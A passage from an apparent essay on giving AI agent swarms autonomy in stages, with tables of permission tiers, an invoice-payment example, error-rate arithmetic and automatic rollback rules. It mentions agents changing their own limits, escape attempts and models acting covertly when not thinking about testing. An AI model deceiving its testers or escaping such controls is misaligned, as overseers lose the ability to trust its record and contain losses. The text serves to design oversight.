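| Tools and credentials | Reading task data, writing drafts | Reversible edits, with permissions that expire | Administrator rights; changing their own limits | Repeated tests in which agents with valid permissions face planted temptations |
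| Network reach | No connection, or reading from listed sites | Fixed-form requests to listed partners | Posting or logging in anywhere on the internet | Failed escape attempts by the strongest models, with outside testers |
| Time and budget | Hours of reversible work under a group cap | Days, if a live monitor covers every agent | Runs without a cap | Measured times from first bad action to full stop |
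| Number of agents | Hundreds on divisible work with narrow permissions | Thousands, if isolated and if software can check the results | Agents that start others without a group limit | Clean tests at full size, in many separate batches |
| Communication | Fixed forms | Free text in a channel that a monitor reads | Unmonitored text, especially between different owners | Low measured spread of planted false orders |
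| Lasting memory | Private notes that expire | Shared notes with a named source and an expiry date | Shared notes that any agent can rewrite | Tests in which agents correct planted false notes |
| Spending | Proposals only | Small payments to known recipients under a group limit | Open access to an account | Full reconciliation of payments over many separate days |
| Irreversible actions | None without approval | Those with a small loss that the company bears itself | Those that could seriously harm outsiders | Reliable ways to delay, cancel or compensate |
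| Human approval | Automatic approval of routine, reversible steps | Sampled review of small, capped losses | No person responsible for the group | Planted errors that software catches more often than people do |

Someone who favours caution could object that a deceptive agent would also produce a clean record. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 30,000 runs may be no stronger evidence than 300. There is some evidence for this worry, since the models OpenAI and Apollo tested acted covertly more often when they weren't thinking about being tested. More runs can't answer the objection. The best response is to let a record justify risking only losses that the company could bear if the record were misleading, and to rely on enforced limits for everything else.

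An advocate of wider freedom could reply that nobody asks a new clerk for 3,000 flawless payments, and that people are a weak standard of safety, since most of the human testers approved an obviously dangerous command. Developers also release new models so often that a company that restarts its count each time may never finish, and would keep paying clerks to approve payments in the meantime. These are good reasons to compare agents with the clerks' measured error rate instead of with perfection, and to use tests that take weeks. They are weaker reasons to oppose group limits, because agents can make the same mistake in two hundred places at once, unlike a careless clerk.

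### Widening the invoice swarm in steps

The manufacturer can begin with the tightly bounded version on a copy of its accounting system. Working out which permissions the agents need is difficult, but Microsoft Execution Containers, isolated environments whose limits the operating system enforces, can help. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* explains that one mode allows and records actions outside the permissions, while another blocks and records them. The company could use the first mode on the copy to draw up its rules and the second on the live system, where a sudden rise in blocked actions would be an early warning.

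The most valuable step is to let agents release small payments without a clerk's approval. If they would release 200 payments a day, none over 500 euros, and each approval costs two euros, automatic release saves 400 euros a day. Since a wrong payment costs at most 500 euros, a clerk who catches every mistake is worth paying for only if more than one payment in 250 would be wrong.

To show that the rate is lower, the company needs 750 independent clean payments. At a correlation of 0.1, a day's 200 payments count as fewer than ten independent ones, so the test takes about 80 working days. The company can avoid the four-month wait by replaying 80 past days of invoices whose correct outcomes it already knows. Past invoices contain few tricks aimed at AI agents, so testers would have to add some.

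A separate danger is losing a whole day's payments at once. If the payment software limits the group to 50,000 euros a day, such a loss would wipe out 125 days of savings. The company would need 375 clean days to show that this happens less than once every 125 days. If every payment were held for a day and clerks could cancel four-fifths of a bad batch in that time, the loss would fall to 10,000 euros, or 25 days of savings. The company would then need only 75 clean days, 300 fewer than without the delay.

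| Step | New freedom | Test to pass first | Expires after | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 agents propose live payments; a clerk releases each one | A week on the copy with no planted false invoice proposed, plus a successful stop drill | Three months | An agent reaches any system outside its scope |
| 2 | 200 agents do the same work | The same tests at full size, in many small batches | Three months | One error appears in several agents' work on the same day |
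| 3 | Agents release payments under 500 euros to suppliers with unchanged bank details, with the daily limit and the delay | 80 replayed days without a wrong payment, and no success for planted tricks | Three months | A payment goes to a wrong account, or the log has a gap |
| 4 | Agents ask suppliers for missing documents by a fixed form | Planted replies with false orders, none of which changes a payment | Three months | A reply changes what an agent is trying to do |

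Each step adds one kind of freedom, so the company can tell what caused a new problem. At every step, people control larger payments, changes to bank details and the limits themselves. When a permission expires, the agents return to the previous step unless a named manager renews it after looking at the record. When the company introduces a new model, the agents immediately return to step 2, where a clerk releases every payment, and stay there until the model passes the replay.

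Reductions in the agents' freedom should also be automatic, because requiring a meeting first risks the kind of confusion that kept OpenAI's September run going. A payment to a wrong account would lower the agents' spending limit to zero the same day, but the experiment could continue. With one failure in the record, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the company would need about 125 days with only that failure, instead of 80 days with none. If investigators find that the mistake could have affected every agent, the company should fix the cause and restart the count.

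The clerks would approve fewer payments but would have to check more of them afterwards. A random sample of ten payments a day would include only one in twenty of the wrong payments, which is far too few to keep the record accurate. The company would also need to match every payment against its suppliers' statements, which ordinary software can do without an agent.
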